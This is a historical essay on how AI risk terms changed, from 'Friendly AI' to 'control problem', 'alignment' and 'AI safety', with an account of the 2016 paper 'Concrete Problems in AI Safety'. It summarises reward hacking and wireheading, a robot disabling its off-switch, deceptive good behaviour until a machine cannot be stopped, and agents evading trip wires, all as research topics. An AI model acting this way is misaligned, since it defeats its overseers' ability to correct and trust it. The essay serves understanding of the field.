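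Yudkowsky's second complaint was that most of MIRI's supporters liked technology and would hear "safe" as a "technophobic codeword". He asked readers to imagine a campaign for "safe nuclear power plants, instead of the nuclear plants we have now". If a power company ran it, opponents of nuclear power would answer that the company's plants were still not really safe. If people outside the industry ran it, which was closer to MIRI's position, supporters of nuclear power would think the campaigners wanted to make good modern plants sound unsafe and would never be satisfied. In his view, technophiles expected anyone who talked about "safety" to keep raising the standard until a technology had almost disappeared, as they believed had happened with nuclear power, genetically modified food and new medicines. Many people already believed, wrongly, that MIRI wanted hugely expensive precautions against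 a tiny chance of disaster, and he thought the word would confirm this.

Yudkowsky's defence of the old name was much weaker than his attack on the new one. He claimed that "Friendly AI" was there "to just not sound like anything, more or less", and that any replacement should also have no associations, perhaps by using a Greek or Latin root. But in 2001 he had presented the word as meaning benevolent, and by 2014 it reminded some people of C-3PO. One reader suggested "Certus-AI", after a Latin word for dependable, but its resemblance to "certifiable" was noticed in the thread. If there was no suitable Greek or Latin name, Yudkowsky preferred "high-assurance AI".

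Muehlhauser replied that most of these objections applied to "safe AGI" but not to "AGI safety". Yudkowsky had said that he could not imagine Bruce Schneier, a well-known cryptographer, supporting anything called "safe computing". Muehlhauser pointed out that Schneier worked happily in a field called "computer security". The name of a field implies that its researchers can provide some security, whereas "safe" in front of a product sounds like a promise that nothing will go wrong. This is a good answer to the complaint about perfection, but a weaker one to the complaint about codewords, because people who suspect safety campaigners will suspect them whatever the word order.

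He accepted that "safety" might suggest a patch added later, but thought this a small problem. A listener could start from "AGI safety" and learn afterwards that designers would have to build safety into an AGI from the start. He called the term a rung in "Wittgenstein's ladder", the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's image of a ladder that the reader throws away after climbing it. He thought "Friendly AI" would not work as a first rung because many clever or influential people would not accept the term.

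Muehlhauser disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly over whose reaction mattered most. Technophiles gave MIRI money, but Muehlhauser thought a shortage of brilliant researchers was holding the institute back, and that money would follow if it could attract them. A "whimsical home-brewed term" made them harder to attract. He also said he cared more than Yudkowsky about reaching policymakers, where the term was also a handicap. Muehlhauser was more persuasive about which audience mattered, because Yudkowsky had described how existing supporters might react, while MIRI had spent the previous eighteen months trying to present itself to people who were not yet supporters.

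### Would a new name have meant the same thing?

Several readers objected that the proposed names did not mean the same thing. "Safe AGI" would include a machine that was Unfriendly but too stupid to be dangerous. "AGI safety" could suggest research on keeping an AI of doubtful goals from becoming powerful, rather than on giving a powerful AI good goals. One reader argued that the safest and most controlled AGI would mostly automate existing jobs, which would suit governments and the rich. He wanted a Friendly AGI that could achieve human goals better than people could. To him, "safe" usually meant changing as little as possible, so the new name would have left out what he most hoped for.

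Other suggested names had their own connotations. One reader recommended "secure AI" because talk of security gets "Organizations With Money" to spend it, more than ten years before the British government put "Security" in the name of its AI institute. Others replied that the phrase suggests protection from hackers, and that a secure facility "may well contain nuclear bombs". Someone else proposed a different name for each audience: "safe AI" for the general public, "superintelligence control" for academics, and "Friendly AI" only for the simplest explanations. That would have solved the problem of tact but made it harder to tell whether everyone was discussing the same subject.

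"Friendly" also had a merit that few people mentioned in 2014. It describes how a very powerful being behaves towards weak ones. A commenter on Krueger's *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* still prefers the term for this reason, arguing that an ant has no use for a human who is "aligned" with its goals and cannot expect any human to be "safe", but benefits from one who is friendly to ants.

### The poll and what followed

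The thread also included a poll on the best-sounding name. The vote counts are missing from the archived thread, but the comments give some idea of the result. One person noticed "a front runner", which he already tended to use, and Muehlhauser wrote that even LessWrong's readers, whom he would have expected to like "Friendly AI" more than anyone else did, could see better alternatives. The leader was probably "AGI safety", which several commenters called the best option. The poll was weak evidence of what outsiders would prefer, because it measured insiders' guesses. When somebody pointed out that LessWrong's readers were not the target audience, another commenter replied that they had voted for the name they thought would be most effective with other people.

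People in the thread discussed a strategic renaming, but nobody announced a decision. MIRI's drafts of its research agenda still used "Friendly AI" in October 2014. A few weeks later, the agenda used "aligned" instead, which was not among Muehlhauser's candidates. "Friendly AI" had become hard to keep because it embarrassed people who spoke to governments and hoped to recruit scientists, and because its inventor was ready to consider alternatives.

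A better term could remove only some of the embarrassment. Muehlhauser listed other "red flags" that put researchers off, including a tone that was "shockingly-arrogant-for-academia" and an apparent ignorance of related work. That October, *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014) answered a critic who had called MIRI "primarily a fanfic and blog-post producing organization". It argued that the description was partly unfair, since Yudkowsky's fan fiction was mostly his own hobby. But the critic was complaining about what MIRI produced, so a new name for its research could not have answered the complaint.

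Later events supported both men. Muehlhauser was right that researchers and officials would accept "safety", which by 2023 was in the names of two government institutes. Yudkowsky was right that the word would not convey his meaning, since people came to use it for many other harms from AI. He was also right that some would hear it as a demand for restrictions, as the American commerce secretary seems to have done when he removed it from the US institute's name in 2025.

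## How did "control problem" give way to "alignment"?

In the summer of 2014, while MIRI was looking for a replacement for "Friendly AI", Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, in which he called much the same worry the control problem, "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do" (Bostrom, 2014). Muehlhauser, at MIRI, had feared that "control" would make people think of enslaved robots, and MIRI's staff chose "aligned" instead. By the end of 2020, "alignment" was in the titles of a newsletter, an internet forum and a popular book.

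### Bostrom's control problem

Bostrom explained the problem as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party cannot be sure that another will act in its interest. An AI project can face this problem twice. First, the developers may have different plans from the project's sponsor. In an endnote, Bostrom follows this danger from voters to an elected leader, then to officials, a contracted laboratory and finally a technician, who secretly changes the AI's goal from serving humanity to serving himself. Background checks and audits can reduce that risk. The developers then face a similar problem with the AI itself, for which Bostrom thought the usual remedies would fail. An employer can learn to trust a worker who has behaved well for years, but a superintelligent machine might behave well only until nobody could stop it.

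He was not quite consistent about what the name covered. The text of his ninth chapter divides the control problem into a human part and a machine part, but a summary box on the next page uses the name only for the machine part.

Bostrom sorted the possible solutions into two kinds. Capability control limits what the machine can do, for instance by cutting it off from the internet or shutting it down when it sets off an alarm. Motivation selection shapes its goals. He compared the two to the ways a billionaire might control a charitable foundation. She can shape its motives by writing its purpose into its articles and appointing sympathetic directors, and the law will still restrain it if those motives go wrong. "Control" in his sense therefore included giving a machine good goals, although the everyday word suggests only restraints.

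Bostrom wrote that he had in mind "an earlier time-slice of myself", which he admitted could prove a narrow readership, and he did not claim to have chosen this language for any particular audience. But it suited philosophers and economists. A summary of the chapter published by IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, begins with principal-agent problems, and *Don't worry about superintelligence*, a journal article that rejects Bostrom's pessimism, quotes his definition unchanged. Economists could also use their own methods. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* proposes testing stories about AI risk with "agency rents", a measure of what a principal loses because it cannot fully control its agent. The language was less useful to people who built learning systems, because Bostrom's agent did not exist yet and he argued that its good behaviour in tests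 would prove little.

Bostrom may not have meant "control problem" to replace "Friendly AI". He explained that he avoided "singularity" because he thought it had picked up "techno-utopian connotations" and too many meanings, but he gave no such explanation for "control problem". He also kept using the older vocabulary, warning in his preface about "unfriendly superintelligence". The term looks more like a name for a problem he had defined in his own way than a new name for Yudkowsky's.

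### Norbert Wiener and the word "control"

Some people trace the control problem to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a 1960 article in *Science*, Wiener wrote that if a machine acts too fast for people to interrupt it, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

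Bostrom quoted this passage, but only in an endnote to his first chapter, as an exception to his claim that the pioneers of AI mostly ignored its dangers. When he defined the control problem, he cited work on the economics of incentives, and the book's index has no entry for Wiener. I. J. Good's remark about keeping an ultraintelligent machine "under control", which Bostrom quoted in his main text, is a more likely source for the word "control". But the word is so common that he may not have needed a source.

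It was mostly later readers, then, who made Wiener an ancestor of the problem. One of them, in the LessWrong thread *When was the term "AI alignment" coined*, traced the idea of alignment back at least to Wiener in the 1960s. Wiener's sentence can be cited as a precedent for either name, because it begins with a machine that people cannot interrupt and ends with the need to give it the right purpose.

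### Four weeks in the autumn of 2014

The change at MIRI can be dated from drafts of its research agenda. Rob Bensinger looked through them and reported in the same thread that they used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and "aligned AI" by 20 November. He added that before "aligned" became a technical term, MIRI had already used it in ordinary phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers".

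The agenda came out as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, which MIRI later retitled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). The later edition contains the definition that Christiano cites, of a smarter-than-human system that "reliably pursues beneficial goals". It has a 2014 report number but cites work from 2015, so it is poor evidence for the 2014 wording. But Christiano found the same sentence in a copy the Internet Archive captured on 3 January 2015, so the definition is at least that old.

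An aligned system in this sense is very close to a Friendly AI. Its goals have to be good, and a footnote suggests that they should serve all sentient beings, including animals and any sentient machines. But the agenda also uses "aligned" more narrowly, when it describes the most promising line of research as finding a design that "can at least be aligned with some end goal", whatever that goal is. People later argued for years about whether an aligned machine must be good or merely faithful, and both meanings appear in MIRI's first major document on the subject.

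Nobody at MIRI seems to have explained the choice when they made it. The fullest explanation of why "control" was unsuitable is on a page Yudkowsky had written by January 2017 for Arbital, a website he helped create for explaining difficult ideas. He objects that "control problem" can sound adversarial, as if a rocket were already pointing the wrong way and its makers had to wrestle with it. He also objects to "AI safety", because engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for stopping bridges from falling down. This restated his 2014 complaint about "safe AI", and he still wanted a name that made good behaviour part of the design.

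Bensinger later explained that MIRI preferred "alignment" to "value alignment" because its staff did not want people to mistake one part of the problem, getting a machine to learn what humans value, for the whole. He also thought "value alignment" could suggest that humans and machines each have values and must compromise. Another reason was that Yudkowsky had long reserved "values" for what humanity truly wants.

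These reasons are about accuracy. They show that MIRI cared what the words would make people think, but neither man mentions an audience that the old name had put off or the new one was meant to attract. The switch was deliberate. It may also have been strategic, but the record does not prove that.

### Did Stuart Russell suggest the word?

Bensinger recalls that Russell suggested "alignment" to MIRI in 2014, before anyone used it publicly. Russell was a valuable source for a term because he had co-written the standard AI textbook and ran a centre at Berkeley that MIRI had modelled its own name on. Another participant in the thread remembered Yudkowsky saying that Russell had named the "value alignment problem", and Yudkowsky's Arbital page also credits him. But Bensinger and Yudkowsky both worked at MIRI, so they may have been repeating one shared memory.

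Russell was using similar language that autumn. Russell (2014) warned in *Of myths and moonshine*, an essay published on 14 November, that a machine's utility function "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race". The Future of Humanity Institute quoted these words on its website. In *Who else prefers "AI alignment" to "AI safety"*, a researcher who posts as davidad traces "AI alignment" to the phrase "the value alignment problem" in Russell's essay, and says that Bensinger picked it up there.

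The essay appeared six days before the date by which MIRI's drafts had changed. That fits davidad's account, but it fits Bensinger's equally well, because Russell could have suggested the word privately some weeks earlier and then used it himself. MIRI's earlier phrase about programmers' intentions may even have influenced Russell. The essay shows that Russell was using the word by the time it was published, but not whom he had discussed it with before then.

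A participant in the thread who was co-hosting an event with Russell later reported that Russell, when asked, said he "did not coin the name of the problem". This is second-hand, and it is unclear whether he meant "value alignment", "AI alignment" or both.

An older paper supports him. *User-agent value alignment* (Shapiro and Schachter, 2002) describes conditions under which a person could delegate work to a piece of technology and trust it, even though its "value structure" and its perception of the world differ from theirs. It begins with the principal-agent problem, as Bostrom did twelve years later. So Russell did not invent the phrase, though nobody has shown that he had read the paper. Davidad thought it was a plausible source but noted that it had only 18 citations.

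Similar wording does not prove that one use of a word came from another. *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, notes that the sociologists Randall Stokes and John Hewitt wrote in 1976 about "aligning actions", such as excuses and apologies, which people use to bring their conduct back into line with cultural expectations. The post considers one sense of this to be exactly the modern one, but finds no sign that Yudkowsky knew of it and presumes that he took "alignment" to be an ordinary word. A reader adds that *Dungeons & Dragons* players had for decades been giving their characters an "alignment", which originally meant the side a creature would fight on.

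The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Bensinger claims only that Russell suggested the phrase to MIRI, not that he invented it. Whether Russell did suggest it is still in doubt. The main evidence is Bensinger's memory, though a 2014 email containing the suggestion would settle the question.

### Christiano renames his blog

Christiano was the most important person outside MIRI to adopt the term "alignment." He had used "AI control" to mean getting an AI to try to do what you want, but he renamed his blog in 2017 at the suggestion of Bensinger and MIRI. As Christiano remembers it, Bensinger proposed "alignment" in an email as a synonym for Bostrom's control problem, specifically the part that concerns developers and their AI.

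An identifiable person deliberately changed the name at colleagues' suggestion, and the audience was probably colleagues too. The change let two groups working on related questions use the same name, but they had not agreed on what it meant. Christiano kept his old definition, while Yudkowsky had a much broader one, and neither seems to have noticed the difference for some time.

When they and others later argued about which meaning came first, it was hard to tell because Arbital shows no dates on its pages. The Internet Archive did not capture the relevant page until late 2017, but the page could have existed before then. Christiano at first concluded that Yudkowsky's broad definition came after his own change of name. He conceded the point after another commenter shared a screenshot of an edit from January 2017.

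### From a few blogs to Wikipedia

According to davidad's chronology, the name "alignment" took off in 2018, when the researcher Rohin Shah started his *Alignment Newsletter* in April and the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, opened in July. The writer Brian Christian published *The Alignment Problem* in October 2020. OpenAI and DeepMind had also adopted the term, and davidad concluded that nearly every current use of "AI alignment" came at least partly from MIRI's.

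Davidad also reports that Wikipedia's editors changed "motivation control" to "alignment" in April 2020. They kept Bostrom's scheme and renamed half of it. *AI control problem* (2020), a copy of the encyclopedia's article from that November, still has "control problem" as its title and lists alignment and capability control as major approaches to it. The copy confirms that the new word was in place by November, but not the month of the change.

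The name was also slower to reach outsiders. The person who started the thread in which davidad answered had seen only people from the rationality community, the circle around LessWrong, insist on "AI alignment". They asked whether any other professional or academic group preferred it. A participant who taught undergraduates about the subject at Smith College much preferred "AI safety", because it was far clearer to people who did not know the issues. "Alignment" did not sound silly or alarming, but a newcomer could not guess what it meant.

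### Three definitions and a dictator

"Control" and "alignment" mean different things when a machine serves bad people. Suppose a dictator's laboratory builds a superintelligence that has its own goals and would escape if it could. The laboratory keeps it sealed in a room and lets it answer only yes or no, and the dictator uses its answers to make his rule permanent. Now suppose instead that the machine sincerely wants to do whatever the dictator asks, and he again makes his rule permanent.

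| Term | The problem to solve | Sealed, unwilling machine | Willing machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control problem (Bostrom) | How to control what a superintelligence would do, so that it serves the project that built it | Solved, while the seal holds | Solved |
| Intent alignment (Christiano) | How to build AI systems that are trying to do what their operators want | Not solved | Solved |
| AI alignment (Yudkowsky) | How to develop advanced AI so that running it produces good outcomes in the real world | Not solved | Not solved |

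Under Bostrom's definition, both machines are successes because the project gets what it wants, though he doubted that a superintelligence could be kept sealed in for long. Christiano's definition depends only on what the machine is trying to do. Yudkowsky's depends on the outcome, and a permanent dictatorship is a bad outcome even if the machine helped willingly.

Bensinger's proposed synonym was therefore not exact. How "control problem" relates to "alignment" depends on whose definitions one uses. In 2020, Wikipedia described alignment as one part of the control problem. Bensinger, writing to Christiano, treated the two as the same. Under Yudkowsky's definition, research on sealed rooms is part of alignment whenever it helps make AI turn out well.

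Christiano thought Yudkowsky's definition was extremely bad. Most people believe their work will help AI produce good outcomes, so almost anyone could claim to be working on alignment, including people who studied AI ethics or simply made AI more capable. He also thought people who defined the word so loosely could hardly complain when others used it loosely. His opponents replied that the broad meaning was older and that the Alignment Forum was named after it. They wanted a separate name for Christiano's narrower problem, and he began calling it "intent alignment".

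Christiano is right that a field needs a definition that excludes something, but his own definition can mislead. A company can truthfully call the willing machine aligned, and a listener who has Yudkowsky's meaning in mind will be reassured when they should be alarmed. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger worries about a milder version of this problem. When researchers call a model "pretty aligned", many of them mean that it behaves as intended, as a translation app should, not that anyone could safely hand power to it.

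"Value alignment" has the same difficulty. *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem* (2017) reports that people in AI, when pressed, usually said they meant the user's values, whereas Russell had written about humanity's values. A reader of *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem*, a LessWrong discussion of Russell's views, objected that humans are not aligned with one another, so no machine could be aligned with them all. The question was still open in 2026, when Hu's Stanford lecture slides, *Value Alignment*, listed four possible meanings: what we intend, what we prefer, what is in our interest and what is morally right.

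The economists' language is clearer on this point, because anyone who describes a principal-agent problem has to say who the principal is, while a writer can call an AI "aligned" without saying with whom. Bostrom identified the principal as a project's sponsor, which could be anything from one individual to humanity as a whole. Perhaps this clarity is why economists' terms have outlasted the name Bostrom gave the problem. Korinek and Balwit use agency theory to separate "direct alignment", with whoever operates an AI, from "social alignment", with everybody it affects. The dissertation *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* uses both vocabularies in its title. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) examines when a principal should delegate to an agent whose values differ from its own, and finds that the agent's wider reach can sometimes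 make up for the difference.

### Russell returns to "control"

Neither Bostrom nor Russell settled on "alignment". In a January 2017 presentation, Bostrom (2017) said that the way to improve the odds of a good outcome was to "solve scalable control", along with intelligence and governance.

Russell changed his terms several times. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) preferred "robust" and "beneficial", the adjectives in their title, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. It was apparently Russell who, in an answer published by Edge, urged research on "value alignment", partly because household robots and self-driving cars would need to share many human values. The phrase is also a heading in slides by Russell on MIRI's website. In 2019 he gave his book *Human Compatible* the subtitle *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*.

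His research offers a possible reason. In the slides, Russell describes a robot whose fixed objective gives it an incentive to disable its own off-switch. He proposes leaving the robot uncertain about what humans want. It then has a reason to let them switch it off, since they will do so only if that serves their real objective better. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a later chapter that is almost certainly his, presents this uncertainty as central to keeping control of increasingly capable machines. "Value alignment" could suggest that engineers should install the right values and leave the machine to act on them, which is nearly the opposite of his proposal.

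Scientists may have cared less about which word was used than about who used it. *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible* were both about control. *Book Review* (2020) treats *Human Compatible*, the book it reviews, as proof that top scientists now considered AI safety worth writing about. *Superintelligence* had previously filled that role, the reviewer notes, but it was older and "by a philosophy professor".

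"AI control" has since taken on a narrower meaning in research. *Don't call it AI alignment* describes it as keeping humans able to control powerful AI systems or restricting what those systems can do, as distinct from giving them the right aims.

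## How did "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" address machine-learning researchers?

Yudkowsky had rejected the word "safety" because he thought it suggested a repair added to a finished machine. In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) kept the word but gave it a meaning that suited people who train neural networks. The paper described five problems for machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data or experience. Its lead authors, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, worked at the research group Google Brain, as did Dan Mané. The others were Christiano, then at Berkeley, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and John Schulman of OpenAI.

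### Accidents and a cleaning robot

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, which it defines as "unintended and harmful behavior" that results from a badly designed AI system. The definition covers harm of any size, from a speech recogniser mishearing a doctor to a superintelligence killing everyone, provided nobody meant it to happen. It excludes deliberate harm, which the paper calls "abuse" and lists separately, along with privacy, fairness and economic effects. Unlike "existential risk", the term "accident" identifies a problem by its cause rather than by the size of the harm.

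The authors classify accidents by where the design went wrong. A learning system is trained to score well on an objective function, a formula that stands in for what its designer wants. The designer may choose the wrong formula, or may know the right one but be unable to apply it often enough. Even with the right formula, the system may do harm while it is still learning, or because its training did not prepare it for the place where it has to work. These three kinds of mistake lead to five problems, which the authors illustrate with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

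- **Avoiding negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean, and nothing in its objective mentions vases.
- **Avoiding reward hacking.** If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, the robot may switch off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone, but it can't ask everyone in the office about every object.
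- **Safe exploration.** It should experiment with ways of mopping, but must never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Robustness to distributional shift.** A robot that learned its job in a factory may use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash somebody's pet with soap.

The discussion of side effects in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" shows what the paper means by "concrete". The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty from a robot's reward, proportional to *d(s, s₀)*, the distance between the present state of the room it works in and the room's starting state. But this penalty also gives the robot a reason to stop anyone else from changing the room. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This causes problems when doing nothing is itself dangerous, for instance if the robot is carrying a heavy box.

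"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" then considers penalising the robot's influence over its surroundings. One standard measure of influence is "empowerment", which is how much information an agent's actions could convey to its future environment. By this measure, a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes gives an agent only one bit of influence, because the agent can either press it or not. The paper does not claim to have a solution. It suggests testing possible ones in a simulated room, where an agent has to move a block past vases that nobody has told it to avoid. The layout changes with each test.

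"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggests experiments for the other problems. For scalable oversight, a researcher could show a program its reward on a random 10% of its attempts to balance a pole, and see whether it learns almost as well as it would if it saw every reward. For distributional shift, someone could build a speech recogniser that detects when an accent or background noise has made its transcript unreliable. A graduate student could start on any of these without having an opinion about superintelligence.

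### Superintelligence and the "Futurist Community"

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions superintelligence early and then sets it aside. Its introduction lists concerns about AI, starting with privacy and security and ending with the longer-term effects of powerful AI, for which it cites Bostrom's book. It says that public discussion of accidents has concentrated on "extreme scenarios", such as a superintelligent agent with a badly specified objective. The paper considers these scenarios unnecessary for discussing accidents productively, and says that using them can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". It cites critics who had made this complaint, including the computer scientist Ernest Davis.

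This is advice about how to discuss the risk, and it leaves open how likely the extreme scenarios are. In its conclusion, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says only that the risk of larger accidents is "more difficult to gauge" than that of small ones, and recommends an approach to safety that will stay relevant as systems become more powerful. A sceptic could take this as a polite dismissal of Bostrom, and someone who agreed with him as a plan for getting started.

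The related-work section of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" puts the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community", described as a cross-disciplinary group of academics and non-profits worried about the long-term implications of AI. The paper credits MIRI with studying some of the same problems, "albeit at a more philosophical level", and says that neither group has done much on modern machine learning. By contrast, it describes its own work as the empirical study of practical problems, likely to be useful against both short-term and long-term risks.

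"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was written by researchers who knew MIRI's work well, but it still called MIRI futurist. MIRI had given up the word "Singularity" three years earlier, largely so that researchers would stop confusing it with Kurzweil's kind of futurism.

The label also made the two groups look further apart than they were, since several of the six authors knew people in the "Futurist Community" personally. Christiano had taken part in MIRI's November 2012 workshop with Marcello Herreshoff. According to Open Philanthropy, Amodei and Steinhardt went with its employee Holden Karnofsky to discuss MIRI's strategy in 2013. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" thanks Herreshoff, Karnofsky, Ord and Krueger, alongside well-known machine-learning researchers such as Ilya Sutskever and Jeff Dean. A grant from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks from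 technology, supported Christiano.

### Old words and new ones

Safe exploration and distributional shift already had large technical literatures. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls safe exploration arguably the most studied of its five problems and cites a 2015 survey of "safe reinforcement learning". Most of the paper's examples also used reinforcement learning. The other three problems owed more to people who worried about very advanced AI, who had often used different names for them.

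| Older term | Term in the 2016 paper | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|
| Wireheading | Reward hacking | Amodei and colleagues call reward hacking a generalisation of wireheading |
| Perverse instantiation (Bostrom) | Reward hacking | Inferred, though Amodei made a similar comparison two months later |
| Low-impact agents (Stuart Armstrong) | Avoiding negative side effects | They cite Armstrong's informal discussion from 2012 |
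| AI control (Christiano) | Scalable oversight | A footnote credits an essay on Christiano's *AI Control* blog |
| AGI containment (Babcock, Krámar and Yampolskiy) | A sandbox, as part of "careful engineering" | They cite the paper on containment |

The first row shows the change most clearly. "Wireheading" originally meant stimulating a brain's pleasure centres through a wire. In AI, it means a machine getting its reward by taking over the mechanism that issues it. For example, a program that plays a board game might tamper with the sensor that counts its score. Amodei and colleagues explain that a reward must always be computed somewhere in the physical world, so an agent with enough freedom to act could reach it.

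"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" kept the central idea that tampering need not involve a malfunction, since it is an effective way to get reward. It also kept an alarming consequence that would fit in Bostrom's book. If a human provides the reward, the agent has an incentive to "coerce or harm them" to obtain it.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treated wireheading, in which a machine seizes control of its reward, as one example of a much broader problem. A measure that seems to match the designer's goal can turn out not to, even if the machine never seizes control of its reward. If a designer notices that clean offices use a lot of bleach and rewards a robot for using it, the robot may pour bleach down the drain. An advertising system that prints popular advertisements in larger type will make them more popular still, until the number of clicks is a poor measure of which ones are good.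 In a real experiment, an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to design a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mostly left out the idea that the first serious mistake might also be the last. Bostrom had argued that a superintelligent machine might behave well in every test until nobody could stop it. The paper says that developers of the simple systems of its time can often correct such problems as they go along, without too much harm, though the problems may become more severe. It adds that an agent that has found an easy source of reward will not be inclined to stop, which "could lead to additional challenges" over long periods. That phrase could describe a robot that needs restarting or a machine that fights its operators. The paper comes closest to Bostrom's argument when it discusses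 "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that alert the designers when an agent exploits them. It warns that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise a trip wire and avoid it while doing less obvious harm.

Bostrom's "perverse instantiation" also corresponds to reward hacking. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not use his phrase, but it describes a reward hack as a solution that "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". The idea is the same, whether or not the wording alludes to him. Bostrom's example was a machine that paralyses human faces into smiles, and the paper's is a robot that closes its eyes.

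Not all the institutions involved dropped the older terms. OpenAI's post *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), by Christiano and Greg Brockman, used both "wireheading" and "reward hacking" to name the problem. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), Google's announcement of the paper, used only "reward hacking".

### "AI safety" before 2016

The term "AI safety" is older than *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which does not claim to have coined it. The paper introduces it in quotation marks as a phrase that people often use "in public discussions" for reducing the risk of accidents. In 2012 the Singularity Institute considered calling itself The Center for AI Safety. By 2013 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had published the paper *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, and in 2014 Muehlhauser was recommending "AGI safety".

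The Future of Life Institute's January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico is a less clear precedent for the name. Amodei and colleagues cite the open letter associated with it as a call for work on AI safety, but the word "safety" doesn't appear in the letter's title, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, or in the sentence they quote, which is about reaping AI's benefits "while avoiding the potential pitfalls". The letter did provide evidence that such concerns had become respectable, since 8,600 people had signed it, according to their reference list.

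Amodei's interview with the institute that August suggests what "AI safety" had meant until then (Conn, 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*). He said he had "a disagreement with the AI safety community", by which he meant people who focused on extreme scenarios. Two months after he and his colleagues had applied the term to accidents of every size, he was still using it for the older, narrower group.

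The term "AI safety" was already in use, unlike "MIRI", which was a new name. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" offered machine-learning researchers a broader meaning for the term, covering accidents that ranged from a broken vase to an existential catastrophe.

### Was the broader meaning a strategy?

Krueger thinks that people adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make work on existential risk seem legitimate. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, he says they broadened the subject to include work such as "making self-driving cars not crash", and he gives *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example. He also remembers people talking about "short-term safety" and "long-term safety", which called both preventing car crashes and preventing human extinction "safety". He dislikes those terms because they assumed that extinction was a distant danger.

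He was close to these events, since "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" thanks him for detailed comments. But the date he gives is a year before the paper came out, and he does not say who made the decision or how he knows their reasons.

The authors may instead have thought that present and future failures were the same engineering problem. Amodei told Conn's listeners that his interest had grown out of ordinary failures. He had worked on speech recognisers that did very well with clear recordings of unaccented Americans and terribly with accents or background noise. He also cited Google's photo software, which about a year earlier had labelled people of colour as gorillas, a failure he attributed partly to its training data. He had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky too, and found them thought-provoking. He wanted to work in a "middle space" between their speculation about the far future and a scattered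 technical literature, much of it about particular applications.

Amodei said that many of the long-term risks were instances of the problems the paper described, especially side effects and reward hacking. He thought that if an AI more powerful than human beings had those problems, the result could be some of the scenarios Bostrom described. On this view, a researcher who stopped a cleaning robot from hacking its reward was already working on a small version of existential risk, so nobody needed to disguise that risk as something more ordinary.

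Years later, in *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, Amodei recalled that people usually discussed AI safety in an "abstruse, abstract way", and that he and Olah, another co-founder, wanted to ground it in the machine learning of the time. Another speaker, almost certainly Olah, called the paper "almost a kind of political project". Because many people did not take safety seriously, he and his colleagues looked for problems that researchers already considered reasonable, and for credible authors at several institutions. He talked to about twenty researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing the paper. Looking back, he doubted that these had been the right problems, but he thought the paper had been important as "a consensus-building exercise".

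The speaker's account is better evidence of strategy than Krueger's recollection, because he was describing his own aims and had little to gain from calling his own research political. It is still a memory from years later, but it shows that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was a deliberate attempt to win over machine-learning researchers through its choice of problems and colleagues. It doesn't show that the words "AI safety" were chosen for the same reason.

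Early drafts could show how much the strategy affected the content. If the authors originally included a problem that arises only in superintelligent machines and removed it after colleagues at Google objected, that would support Krueger. If the list hardly changed during those twenty conversations, the authors probably believed in it from the start.

Two posts published on the same day would have given their readers very different ideas of why the paper mattered. Olah told Google's readers that most previous discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative", and that the five problems were "minor issues today" which would matter for future systems. Karnofsky (2016), in a post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recommended the paper to anyone who wanted to know whether "potential risks from advanced AI" could be reduced. He disclosed that four of the paper's authors were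 friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy.

That difference fits Krueger's account, but Karnofsky did not co-write the paper. Amodei was quite consistent. He told the Future of Life Institute, whose audience was likely to sympathise with fears about superintelligence, that he was most interested in "problems that we can attack empirically today". If he had been using everyday accidents as cover for a concern about extinction, that would have been a good place to admit it.

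His later research also suggests that he took the problems seriously for their own sake. He had promised to follow the paper with experiments on real systems. 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017) lists the paper next to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, which he and Christiano wrote with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. That work trained systems on people's judgements of what the systems should do, which is close to scalable oversight. This does not refute Krueger, because someone whose real concern was extinction might have run the same experiments.

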